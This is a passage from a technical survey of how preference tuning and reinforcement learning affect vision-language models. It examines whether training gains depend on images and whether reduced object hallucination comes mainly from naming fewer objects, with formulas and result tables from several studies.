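Second, current models get their priors from language pretraining, while the priors in VQA-CP came from answer frequencies in a training set, which Agrawal and colleagues could rearrange. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models, each on a different kind of text, and then adapted them to images. They found that performance on visual questions varied considerably with the text. Reshuffling a dataset cannot reverse priors learned in pretraining. These priors are also much broader than a habit of answering "no", so a small fine-tuning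 run may change only some of them.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of training methods on Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that training can make the surprising answer the model's default guess more often. Without the image, the model answered 147 ViSiP-Bench questions correctly before training, 209 after NaPO, a form of preference optimization, and 385 after a method labelled Post-hoc. The average effect of the image on the log-odds of the correct answer also rose, from 10.6 to 16.3 with NaPO and 19.8 with Post-hoc. The training seems to have changed both the model's priors and its response to the image, although a general sharpening of its probabilities would also increase the measured effect of the image.

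The methods of VQA research apply to preference tuning better than its numerical results do. Breaking down gains by answer type showed that HINT and SCR had mostly changed how often the system said no, and a POPE score can likewise fail to reveal a shift in the yes ratio. Testing the same trained model both where its priors help and where they mislead would show whether tuning has only exchanged one kind of error for another. The most useful method is Shrestha and colleagues' control, which keeps the training procedure, corrupts the information that supposedly produces the gain, and measures how much of the gain remains. For preference tuning, the corresponding experiment is to train on the same answer pairs without the images.

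## Does preference training require the model to look at the image?

*MDPO* (Wang et al., 2024) trained a model on preference pairs with the images removed. The model did about as well on a hallucination test as a copy trained on the complete pairs. This is possible because a model can lower the DPO loss through wording alone.

### Splitting the preference margin

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, give a formula that separates the contribution of the wording from that of the image. It starts from the margin, which is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

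$$G(m) = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)$$

The same model also assigns each answer a probability when it receives only the question. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the effect of the image on that answer:

$$\ell(m; y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q) + \ell(m; y)$$

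Substituting this for both answers and regrouping gives

$$G(m) = \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}_{\Delta_t} + \underbrace{\ell(m; y_w) - \ell(m; y_l)}_{\Delta_m}$$

The text-only part $\Delta_t$ is the margin the model would have without the image, and the image-dependent part $\Delta_m$ is what the image adds. The equation holds for every model and every pair because it only adds and subtracts the same two terms.

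The boat photograph, whose rejected description adds fishing poles that are not there, can serve as an example with invented numbers. Log-probabilities are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a margin of 4 nats makes one answer about 55 times as probable as the other. Suppose the base model, going by the words alone, favours the fishing poles by 6 nats, and the photograph shifts the margin by 4 nats towards the correct description. The model still prefers the wrong answer by 2 nats. Training could reverse that preference in either of these ways:

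| | Text-only part | Image-dependent part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| After training that changes the response to wording | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| After training that changes the use of the image | −6 | +8 | +2 |

The difference appears on a second photograph, in which the men are fishing. A model that has only changed its response to wording also favors the description without poles by 4 nats more than before, even though omitting them is a mistake here. If the model had learned to use the image better, its margin would have shifted toward the description with poles.

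DPO compares the model's margin with that of the reference model, so the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\Delta_t - \Delta_t^{\text{ref}}) + (\Delta_m - \Delta_m^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the margin 4 nats above the reference model's lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.513. The loss is the same whether all 4 nats come from the text-only part of the margin or all 4 come from the image-dependent part. It is also 0.513 if the text-only part rises by 6 nats and the image-dependent part falls by 2, so training can lower the loss while reducing the model's use of the image.

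An extra nat of margin lowers the loss equally whether it comes from wording or from use of the image, so which part grows depends on which is easier for the network to change. Early progress on wording then reduces the training signal for using the image. At the start of training, one more nat lowers the loss by about 0.05, but once the margin is 40 nats above the reference, one more nat lowers it by less than 0.002. For an 80-token description, 40 nats is only half a nat per token, so a consistent difference in style could supply it.

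Some datasets would rule this out. Suppose the training set contains the same question and the same two answers twice, once with an image that makes the first answer right and once with an image that makes the second right. If training shifts the text-only part by $t$ and leaves the rest alone, the two losses add up to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta t) - \log\sigma(-\beta t) \;\ge\; 2\log 2$$

with equality only at $t = 0$. Any change based on wording gains on one pair and loses at least as much on the other. Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to questions in VQA v2, but ordinary preference sets have a single image for each pair of answers. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) describes the consequence for models that read pathology slides. Expectations raised by the question still separate two answers about one slide, "so the loss can fall without reading the tissue". Its remedy is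 a second real slide with the opposite finding.

In terms of the three explanations, both hedging and prior suppression change the text-only part, as does any improvement in style. Better use of evidence changes the image-dependent part. The split is less clean in practice, because researchers have to decide what "without the image" means. They can delete the image or replace it with a blank, and the results differ. In Ye and colleagues' geometry experiments, for instance, an untrained model answered 9.0 percent of the problems correctly with a grey canvas and 6.8 percent with no image at all. Comparing two real images, as the image-swap test does, avoids the choice because the text-only part cancels:

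$$G(m) - G(m') = \Delta_m(m) - \Delta_m(m')$$

Feng and colleagues call a model insensitive across images when this difference is close to zero. In their equation, the margin equals the text-only part when $\Delta_m$ is zero, and that part can be very large. This contradicts their claim that a near-zero image-dependent part implies a near-zero margin. A tuned model can therefore separate preferred from rejected answers confidently without using the image, so high accuracy on preference pairs is not evidence of grounding.

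Feng and colleagues' direct evidence that the model is insensitive to images comes from its internal representations. Using 200 samples, they masked the most informative regions of the images and compared the model's representations of the original and masked versions. The two sets largely overlapped in a base LLaVA model, and they still overlapped after DPO. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because masking could clearly shift each image's representation in a different direction while leaving the overall distribution much the same.

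### Preference training with the images removed

The algebra shows that a model could satisfy DPO through wording, and Wang and colleagues tested whether one does. They used Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, and 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, the dataset behind *Silkie* (2023). VLFeedback has 80,000 instructions with answers from 12 vision-language models and GPT-4V's judgements of which answers are better. They trained one copy of Bunny with DPO on the pairs with their images and another on the same pairs without images. On MMHalBench, with images provided to both copies, the one trained without images scored about the same as the other or slightly better.

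This was the first demonstration that preference tuning might not depend on the images in its own training data, but it was a small one. MMHalBench has 96 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, with higher marks for answers that are informative and free of hallucination. The base model averaged 2.11, and ordinary DPO raised that to 2.28. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average of 96 has a standard error of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.17 gain. Larger improvements were possible on this test, since Wang and colleagues' own method, which also compares images, reached 2.96. The experiment shows that ordinary DPO got little from these images. It doesn't show how much of a large reduction in hallucination, such as RLAIF-V's, would survive without images.

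The choice of data probably favoured the result as well. Answers from 12 different models differ in style, and if GPT-4V tends to prefer the stronger models, a learner can do well by recognising their style. Zhao and colleagues had already found that DPO exploited a difference in style between preferred and rejected answers. There are fewer such clues in RLHF-V, whose corrected answers keep most of the original text, and in RLAIF-V, whose pairs come from a single model.

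Later studies have mostly tested related questions rather than repeating the experiment on other models and data. For example, *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* ran ordinary DPO on corrupted images to test whether those images alone explained the gains of a method that compares images. The image-comparing method still scored higher.

### Reward models that do not need the image

The closest parallel comes from reward models, which take an image, a question and an answer and return a score. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a DPO-tuned model implicitly defines such a score through its probabilities. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built explicit reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model. They trained a separate one on each of three preference datasets and measured how often it scored the preferred answer higher on unseen pairs from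 the same dataset, where random choice would give 50 percent. The datasets were VLFeedback, which Wang and colleagues used; POVID, Zhou and colleagues' set of answers with inserted errors; and RLHF-V, which contains the human corrections.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
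| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Models that never received an image kept between 95 and 99 percent of the above-chance accuracy. The last row is more informative, because those models had the images in training and could have learned to rely on them. Removing the images at test time lowered their scores by only 2.8 points on average.

Answer length explains little of the reward models' accuracy without images. The preferred answer is longer in 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's pairs, 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's and 31.5 percent of POVID's, but accuracy without images dropped only slightly when Li and colleagues selected test pairs in which neither the preferred nor the rejected answer was usually longer. Matching word counts, as RLAIF-V does, would therefore leave most of the textual clues in place. In POVID, they traced one such clue to the errors GPT-4V had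 inserted, which often describe things the question did not ask about. A model can learn to mark down irrelevant detail without checking whether it is true. In a constructed example, small wording changes to both answers made the reward models fail, with or without images.

These clues also transfer poorly between datasets. The models trained and tested with images averaged 91.4 percent on their own dataset and 68.1 percent on the other two. A model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but scored 47.8 percent when tested on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

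Li and colleagues used a text-only reward model to sort the pairs in each transfer test into those it got right and those it got wrong. Models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the pairs it got right. Li and colleagues conclude that textual shortcuts dominate these models' scoring. Some of the gap would appear anyway, since any two models trained on the same data share errors and some pairs are harder or badly labelled. But a model that mainly used the image should do reasonably well where the wording misleads, and these models did not.

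The evidence that preference data contains textual shortcuts is therefore strong, and it covers both human corrections and AI-generated pairs. It is weaker evidence about tuned models, because they have to generate text, whereas reward models only rank existing text.

### Contextual Preference Gain

A more direct approach is to measure how much a tuned model's preference depends on its input. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a quantity for this called Contextual Preference Gain. It uses the score inside the DPO loss,

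$$S(x) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]$$

where $x$ is everything the model receives and $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as before. If $x'$ is the same input with some useful context removed, then

$$\text{CPG}(x, x') = S(x) - S(x')$$

A positive value means the context strengthens the preference for the correct answer more in the tuned model than in the reference model.

If the missing context were the image, this would be exactly the measurement that the question calls for. The text-only parts would cancel and leave

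$$\text{CPG} = \beta\,(\Delta_m - \Delta_m^{\text{ref}})$$

which is the change in the image-dependent part since training began, multiplied by $\beta$. In the main test, however, Ko and colleagues removed something else. Each training example came with an auxiliary caption, an accurate description of the image placed in the prompt, and the degraded input lacks the caption but keeps the image.

They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on about 12,000 such examples. They used DPO and two variants: SimPO, which uses average log-probability per token and needs no reference model, and RDPO, which adjusts for answer length. They computed the gain on 2,000 of the training examples, and the values clustered near zero for all three methods. Across a range of models, those with a higher gain hallucinated less on AMBER and on Object HalBench, a CHAIR-style test of image descriptions.

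Ko and colleagues call the three methods "context-blind", which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The caption repeats information already in the image, so a model that reads images well would have little use for it. The test therefore might not distinguish such a model from one that ignores its input.

The gain measures only the change from the reference model. If the caption adds 10 nats to the margin both before and after tuning, the gain is zero even though the model relies heavily on the caption. A value near zero therefore means that preference tuning did not increase the model's use of the caption. The gain is also scaled by $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ko and colleagues used, a gain of 0.1 corresponds to a full nat, which multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by 2.7.

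The correlation with hallucination does not show that a higher gain causes fewer errors, and an ablation in the same paper gives a reason to doubt it. Ko and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that directly increases the gain. On its own, this term raised the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 2.5 to 3.5 percent in Qwen2-VL-2B and left it at 5.9 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rates improved only with a further term that keeps the correct answer ahead when the caption is missing. A model can raise its gain without improving its answers, by doing worse when it lacks the context.

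### Reinforcement learning without images

The most thorough experiments on training without images come from outside preference tuning. Ye and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. For each question, the model writes several answers, a program checks them against the known solution, and training raises the probability of the answers that did better than the rest of the group. Nobody supplies preferred and rejected answers, so the numbers below do not measure what DPO would do, but the experimental design is still relevant.

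Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry questions with diagrams. They ran four versions of the training, which differed only in what came with each question: the real diagram, a caption of the diagram, no image, or a plain grey canvas. The same 3B model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. Each version ran for 100 steps with three random seeds, and the image encoder stayed fixed. Before training, the model correctly answered 17.5% of the 601 separate test problems with the diagrams and 6.8% without them.

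| Input during training | Gain with real test diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain with no test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 0.238 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Caption | 0.171 | 0.72 | 0.037 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.57 | 0.044 |
| Grey canvas | 0.125 | 0.52 | 0.032 |

More than half of the improvement came without any visual information in training. For the 7B version of the model, the share was higher, at 0.78. Training with real diagrams raised that model's accuracy from 0.235 to 0.483, and training with grey canvases raised it to 0.428, in one run of each. The 95 percent interval for the share is 0.64 to 0.92, which is below 1, so the diagrams did contribute something.

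One mundane explanation is that training taught the models to state their answers in a form the checking program could read. The program could not extract an answer from the untrained 3B model's response on 104 of the 601 problems. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the other 497, and training without visual information still recovered 51 to 54 percent of the gain.

To find out which skills had changed, they used their paired images, here plots of points. When an arrow marked a point and the model had to read its coordinate, the 3B model's accuracy rose by 0.143 after training with real diagrams and by 0.138 after training with grey canvases. When the question only named the point and the model had to find it, accuracy rose by 0.018 with real diagrams, too small a gain to distinguish from zero, and fell by 0.028 with grey canvases. So the model became better at reading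 a value it had already been directed to, and it improved almost as much without real images in training. Neither kind of training clearly improved its ability to find the right place in the image.

The results for the 7B model are somewhat more favourable to training with images. Its accuracy at finding named points rose by 0.035 with real diagrams, and the interval for that gain excludes zero. The 0.012 gain with grey canvases could be due to chance. Images taught the larger model a little about locating things, although it could achieve most of its benchmark gain without them.

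### Better scores and worse grounding in long training

Benchmark scores can also stay high while a visual skill declines. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model with real diagrams for 400 steps in two runs. Benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.436 in one run and 0.453 in the other. Accuracy at finding named points started at 0.455 and rose slightly by step 100, then fell to 0.407 and 0.413. In the first run, the benchmark score barely changed between steps 100 and 400, with a net gain of three problems, even though 137 problems had switched between right and wrong.

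Unlike the shorter runs, these runs also had a trainable image encoder, unfiltered problems, and a reward that included marks for format. The experiment therefore shows that grounding can deteriorate during training with real images, but it does not identify the cause.

Some of the damage from training on grey canvases seems to follow a pattern. Each of the three runs failed on between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. The runs also usually gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 where the correct coordinate was −1. Models trained with real diagrams made many of the same mistakes, so the content of the training images cannot have caused them.

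### Gains that need the image only at test time

The last column of the Geometry3K table looks puzzling beside the others because training without images produced large gains, but these nearly disappeared when the diagrams were removed from the test. If the models had learned to solve the problems from text alone, the gains should have remained.

A model trained without images can make gains that appear only when it sees the image at test time. Suppose that a model solves a problem only if it reads the diagram correctly and then does the geometry correctly. If it reads half the diagrams correctly and, given the right values, finishes the calculation 40 percent of the time, its accuracy is 20 percent. Training without diagrams can improve the calculation, because the text of some problems contains enough information to earn a reward. If the success rate for calculation rises to 70 percent,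 accuracy with diagrams rises to 35 percent. When tested without diagrams, the model scores close to zero both before and after training, because it has no values to calculate with.

Real skills are not so separate, because training on grey canvases made the model better at reading marked values, which requires looking at a plot. The fixed image encoder supplied the same information as before, so the language model must have become better at using or reporting it. Similarly, preference tuning without any images could increase the image-dependent part of the margin. The split therefore identifies a change in the model's behaviour but not the data that caused it.

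The same reasoning applies to hallucination. Suppose the tuned model in the park example leaves out the frisbee because it has learned, from text alone, to end its descriptions sooner. If we replace the photograph with a blank image, almost everything the model names will be false, just as for the base model. This test would correctly show that the tuned model depends heavily on the image, but a developer might wrongly credit the tuning for that. Only training a second model without the images can show whether they caused the gain.

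In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran blind tests on models already trained with one of two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO or DAPO. They report that removing the images hardly lowered the GRPO model's accuracy and raised the DAPO model's by 3.5 percent on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. They conclude that such training produces "blind reasoners".

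Gao and colleagues' finding is hard to reconcile with the results of Ye and colleagues, who also used GRPO on the same family of models. Their Geometry3K models lost most of their accuracy without the diagrams. Even before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 68.2 to 36.6 percent on MathVista without the images. Differences in training data and prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, Gao and colleagues' finding is weak support for the general claim that reinforcement learning makes models stop using images.

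The training data matter. Ye and colleagues trained models on ViRL39K, a broader collection of visual reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by 0.204 when training and testing both used real images, and by 0.149 when both used grey canvases. Unlike on Geometry3K, the models trained on grey canvases learned to answer many more questions without any image.

None of these shares applies directly to preference tuning. A model that declines a geometry problem earns no reward for correctness, so this kind of training gives it no reason to hedge. Preference pairs that penalize false objects do give it a reason, because it can avoid the error by leaving an object out. Text-only training might therefore recover a larger share of the gain in hallucination scores than it did in geometry. It might also recover a smaller share when the preferred and rejected answers are close in style.

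Repeating Ye and colleagues' four conditions with preference tuning would settle this question. The experiment would use data such as RLAIF-V's and test on enough real images to measure a large effect. Wang and colleagues have run the most important comparison, but MMHalBench gives each answer a single rating that combines accuracy and informativeness. Their model trained without images could have earned its rating either by writing more helpful answers or by leaving out doubtful objects, and distinguishing between these requires counting the objects it named.

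## Do tuned models hallucinate less because they name fewer objects?

The four public tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee studied name fewer objects than the base model and hallucinate less. To estimate how much of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects, Lee made the base model end its descriptions early, so that its coverage matched each tuned model's. On COCO photographs, stopping early alone reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the reduction in hallucination for three of the four tuned models.

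### Four tuned versions of one model

The four models differ mainly in the source of their preference pairs. RLAIF-V learned from answers that another vision-language model had checked claim by claim, and HA-DPO from descriptions that GPT-4 had corrected. CSR learned from its own answers, which it scored with help from CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text matches an image. CHAIR-DPO learned from pairs ranked by the hallucination measure itself, with the lower-CHAIRi answer preferred. The developers discarded pairs with equal CHAIRi scores, which left about 70,000 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). Neither CHAIR-DPO's ranking nor RLAIF-V's scoring rule penalizes an answer for leaving out a real object.

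Lee tested the models on 500 random COCO images, on AMBER, and on another 500 COCO images held out for checking. Every prompt was "Please describe this image in detail." The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The table gives results for the first COCO set and for AMBER. All figures are percentages except the two counts per caption.

| Model | CHAIRi | Coverage | F1 | Objects per caption | Words per caption | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER coverage |
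|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.39 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 89.7 | 7.50 | 51.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93.4 | 3.04 | 50.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 2.1 | 77.6 | 3.12 | 46.6 |
| CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75.1 | 4.41 | 45.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 2.8 | 83.5 | 6.61 | 49.8 |

CHAIRi counts every mention of an object, while F1 and the number of objects include each category only once per caption. The difference is large because 57 to 65 percent of mentions on COCO repeat a category the caption has already named.

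RLAIF-V's CHAIRi is less than a quarter of the base model's, yet its F1 is only 1.8 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.01 to 4.0. The other three changes in F1 are smaller, and their intervals also include zero. On the held-out images, no model's F1 rose significantly, and CSR's fell by 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.9.

The objects that tuned models drop are disproportionately false ones. When each category counts once, 26.4 percent of the objects in the base model's captions are false, or about 0.85 per caption. In RLAIF-V's captions the rate is 7.4 percent, or about 0.16 per caption. RLAIF-V's captions name roughly one fewer object each, and the net loss is about two false objects for every real one. A model can achieve something similar without better judgment by stopping earlier, because false objects tend to come late in a description.

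### Comparing models at equal coverage

A language model ends its answer by writing a special end token, which competes with all other tokens at every step. Lee's control changes only the score of that token, in four steps:

1. Add a constant to the end token's score throughout the base model's description, so that the model stops sooner.
2. Measure hallucination and coverage for many values of the constant, which gives a curve from long captions to short ones.
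3. Find the value at which the base model's coverage equals the tuned model's.
4. Compare the two hallucination rates at that point.

With greedy decoding, a larger constant cuts the same caption earlier, at a point where ending it was already nearly as probable as continuing. One run of the base model therefore gives the whole curve. To avoid fitting the constant to chance features of the test images, Lee chose it on half the images and compared the models on the other half, then repeated this with different splits.

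If $H$ is the hallucination rate, the comparison uses three quantities:

$$\text{raw gain} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{tuned}} \qquad \text{remaining gain} = H_{\text{stopped base}} - H_{\text{tuned}}$$

$$\text{share reproduced} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining gain}}{\text{raw gain}}$$

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from 14.39 to 3.39 percent, a drop of 11.00 points, and its coverage is 68.4 percent. When the base model's captions are cut off early enough to match that coverage, they average 52 words and CHAIRi is about 7.65 percent. Cutting off captions, which requires no training, therefore achieves about 6.74 points of the improvement, or 61 percent, and leaves about 4.26 points that it does not reproduce.

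| Model | Images | Raw gain | Remaining gain (95% interval) | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | COCO | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61% |
| | COCO, held out | 11.86 | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) | 58% |
| | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 (2.57 to 4.57) | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | COCO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77% |
| | COCO, held out | 11.84 | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) | 61% |
| | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 (0.92 to 2.30) | 64% |
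| CSR | COCO | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86% |
| | COCO, held out | 9.62 | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74% |
| | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 (−0.70 to 0.55) | 103% |
| HA-DPO | COCO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | 164% |
| | COCO, held out | 4.18 | 1.09 (−0.39 to 3.06) | 74% |
| | AMBER | 0.89 | −0.14 (−1.04 to 0.68) | 115% |

A share above 100 percent means that the stopped base model hallucinated less than the tuned one. HA-DPO's raw gains are small, so its shares are too uncertain to interpret, but its remaining gain is compatible with zero on all three sets.

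RLAIF-V's result on AMBER is the best evidence in the study that tuning can do more than shorten the list of objects. RLAIF-V cut the hallucination rate by more than half while losing only 1.8 points of coverage, and early stopping reproduced only a fifth of that reduction. It was also the only one of the four models with a positive effect in Lee's separate image-swap test. On COCO, its raw gain is only 0.51 points larger than CHAIR-DPO's, a difference that could be due to chance, but at equal coverage it is ahead by 1.87 points, with an interval from 0.27 to 3.36.

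CSR's remaining gain on the first COCO set may come from repeating real objects, which lowers CHAIRi. If two captions each invent a frisbee, the one that mentions a real dog four times has a lower CHAIRi than the one that mentions it once. Multiplying CHAIRi by the number of mentions per caption gives the number of false mentions per caption, which repeating real objects does not lower. At equal coverage, CSR makes about 0.34 false mentions per caption and the stopped base model about 0.29, so CSR's advantage disappears. CHAIR-DPO keeps a slight advantage, with 0.23 against 0.26. RLAIF-V makes 0.19 false mentions against 0.35, so its advantage does not depend on repetition.

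### Why matching caption length misses the effect

Many evaluations control for brevity by comparing captions of equal length, but that would have hidden the problem here. When Lee used the same early stopping to match word counts, it reproduced only 0 to 24 percent of the gain.

This is because the tuned models name fewer objects without writing proportionally less. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the base model but names about a third fewer objects, so the base model doesn't need to be stopped early to match its length. At equal coverage, the tuned models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's. The extra text describes the same objects in more detail or comments on the atmosphere. RLAIF-V's scoring rule could have encouraged this, because it scores padding above doubtful claims even between answers of equal length.

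Unchanged length is therefore weak evidence that a model says as much as before. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), DPO on a two-billion-parameter model lowered CHAIRi from 8.3 to 7.3 percent when a check had verified the preferred answers. Only one of the three sets of training pairs shortened the captions, which argues against length as the main cause, but the model could still have named fewer objects. The paper also says the effect does not depend on the preference labels, but its numbers hardly support this, since randomly chosen pairs lowered CHAIRi by only 0.1 points.

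### Making the tuned models write longer

If the tuned models lost coverage because they stopped too soon, they should recover it when made to continue. Lee tested this by reversing the control and subtracting up to 10 from the end token's score, which divides the odds of stopping at any step by up to about 22,000.

Some captions became much longer but gained almost no objects. Lee compared the models at the highest coverage each reached with fewer than 5 percent of its captions hitting the 512-token limit. On COCO, RLAIF-V had recovered 2 percent of its lost coverage, CSR 4 percent and CHAIR-DPO 9 percent. On AMBER, they had recovered 17, 8 and 24 percent. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, while objects per caption rose from 2.06 to 2.13. The longer captions added 989 object mentions across the COCO set, of which 38 named a new category. RLAIF-V, for instance, added a sentence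 about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the cake and the people.

HA-DPO, by contrast, had lost only 4.5 points of coverage and recovered 58 percent of that loss on COCO. When Lee pushed it to match the base model's coverage, 61 percent of its captions reached the length limit, and most of their object mentions were repetitions.

In this test, the other three models omit certain objects and keep writing. This rules out the simplest interpretation of the equal-coverage result, that they hallucinate less because they stop early. Early stopping can still reproduce much of the reduction in their hallucination rate. Lee therefore treats the share as a measure of what another policy can reproduce and makes no claim about what training did.

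Silent abstention and prior suppression could both cause these omissions. Lee sorted the omitted objects only by whether they were in the image, which does not distinguish between the two.

### Restoring the missing objects

On the first COCO set, the base model's descriptions of the same images named 47 to 48 percent of the real categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. To repair the tuned captions, Lee took every object that only the base model named, kept those to which it had given a high enough probability, and appended a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." The procedure does not check these objects against the image. Lee set the probability threshold on the first COCO set to bring coverage back to the base model's level, then used the same threshold on the held-out images.

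Coverage returned, and so did most of the hallucinations. The false-object rate in the table is the share of named objects that are not in the image, counting each category once per caption.

| Model | Coverage, before → after | False-object rate, before → after | Appended objects that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.1 | 26.9 | |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 | 41.4% |
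| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 | 44.6% |

More than half of the restored objects were false. In one parking-lot picture, the procedure put back a truck that RLAIF-V had missed and added a car and a fire hydrant that did not exist. The restored captions still have slightly fewer false objects than the base model's, because the tuned captions they start from are so accurate. Part of that advantage arises because the procedure stops just short of the base model's coverage. At equal coverage, only RLAIF-V's restored captions are clearly better than those of an early-stopped base model, by 3.10 points (0.31 to 5.21). The differences for CHAIR-DPO and CSR are close to zero.

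Restoration also gives an idea of what the tuned models left out. Across the three models, about 40 percent of the objects that only the base model named were real, compared with 73 percent of all the objects in its captions. A developer who wants few errors might be glad to lose these objects, but a user who depends on the description would also lose the real ones among them. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, restoring the old coverage removes nearly all the benefit of tuning. That does not mean the tuned models can no longer recognise the objects, since restoration takes them from the base model's caption.

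### Training only the decision to stop

Two years earlier, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, had reduced hallucination by changing only how a model learns to stop. They argued that the descriptions used in ordinary training are too detailed and often mention things the model cannot make out. Wherever such a description continues, training lowers the probability of ending at that point, so the model learns to keep going after it has described everything it can see.

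Their remedy is a small change to the standard training loss. Wherever the training text continues, the new loss leaves the end token out of the probability calculation, so training cannot lower its probability. Where the text ends, training raises the end token's probability as usual. The method uses no preferred or rejected answers.

After one pass through 150,000 existing training examples with a modified loss, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate (CHAIRi) fell from 15.4 to 11.3 percent, its coverage from 77.1 to 74.3 percent, and its average response length from 100.6 to 76.2 words. The same training with the ordinary loss left the hallucination rate about the same. About 72 percent of the objects the model no longer mentioned were hallucinated. Its accuracy on POPE did not improve, as one would expect if the training had changed little besides when the model stops writing.

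Yue and colleagues also tested what the stopping decision depends on. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop, while attaching a second image or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description made it less likely. They conclude that the model compares what it has written with the image. Lee's control is therefore stronger than it may appear. It adds the same constant to the end token's probability for every image, but that probability already depends on the image, so the base model still stops sooner when it has less left to describe. This dependence also explains why Yue and colleagues' method lost less coverage than cutting every caption by a fixed proportion.

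### The same trade-off without training

Fazli and colleagues found the same trade-off in methods that change only how a model generates text, and they call it risk suppression. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, a method called CEI lowered CHAIRi from 14.8 to 9.5 percent but also lowered coverage from 79.6 to 68.6 percent. Two other methods, VCD and M3ID, which are designed to strengthen the influence of the image, raised both hallucination and coverage on the same model.

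For LLaVA-NeXT, Fazli and colleagues report a correlation between hallucination and coverage of 0.73 on COCO and 0.70 on AMBER. Both correlations are uncertain because each is calculated from seven points (the unmodified model and its six variants).

They did not compare methods at equal coverage, but Lee's results allow a rough comparison, because both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images with the same prompt and got similar scores for the base model. In Lee's study, stopping early enough to reduce coverage to 67.9 percent lowered CHAIRi to about 7.7, while CEI had a worse score of 9.5 at slightly higher coverage. Another method, AFTER, scored 10.5 at 76.5 percent coverage, and early stopping scored 10.6 at 76.4 percent. The two studies used different images, so small gaps mean little, but neither method has a visible advantage over ending the caption sooner.

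Some results on AMBER are exceptions. A method called CAAC reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 31.3 to 23.0 percent, while coverage fell only from 48.7 to 48.3. AFTER lowered that share slightly and raised coverage by 2.7 points. Fazli and colleagues did not test preference tuning. They present risk suppression as a pattern in the scores and do not claim that it is the mechanism behind each method.

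### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

Training can reduce hallucination with little loss of coverage. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on InstructBLIP, another open model. They rewarded F1 rather than a low CHAIRi alone, so missing a real object also lowered the reward. CHAIRi fell from 25.8 to 6.8 percent, while coverage fell only from 71.3 to 70.2 percent.

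One of their examples is a photograph of a skier. The original model's description added a snowboarder, a crowd of spectators, trees and a chairlift, none of which were in the photograph. The trained model described the skier and included a statement that nobody else was visible.

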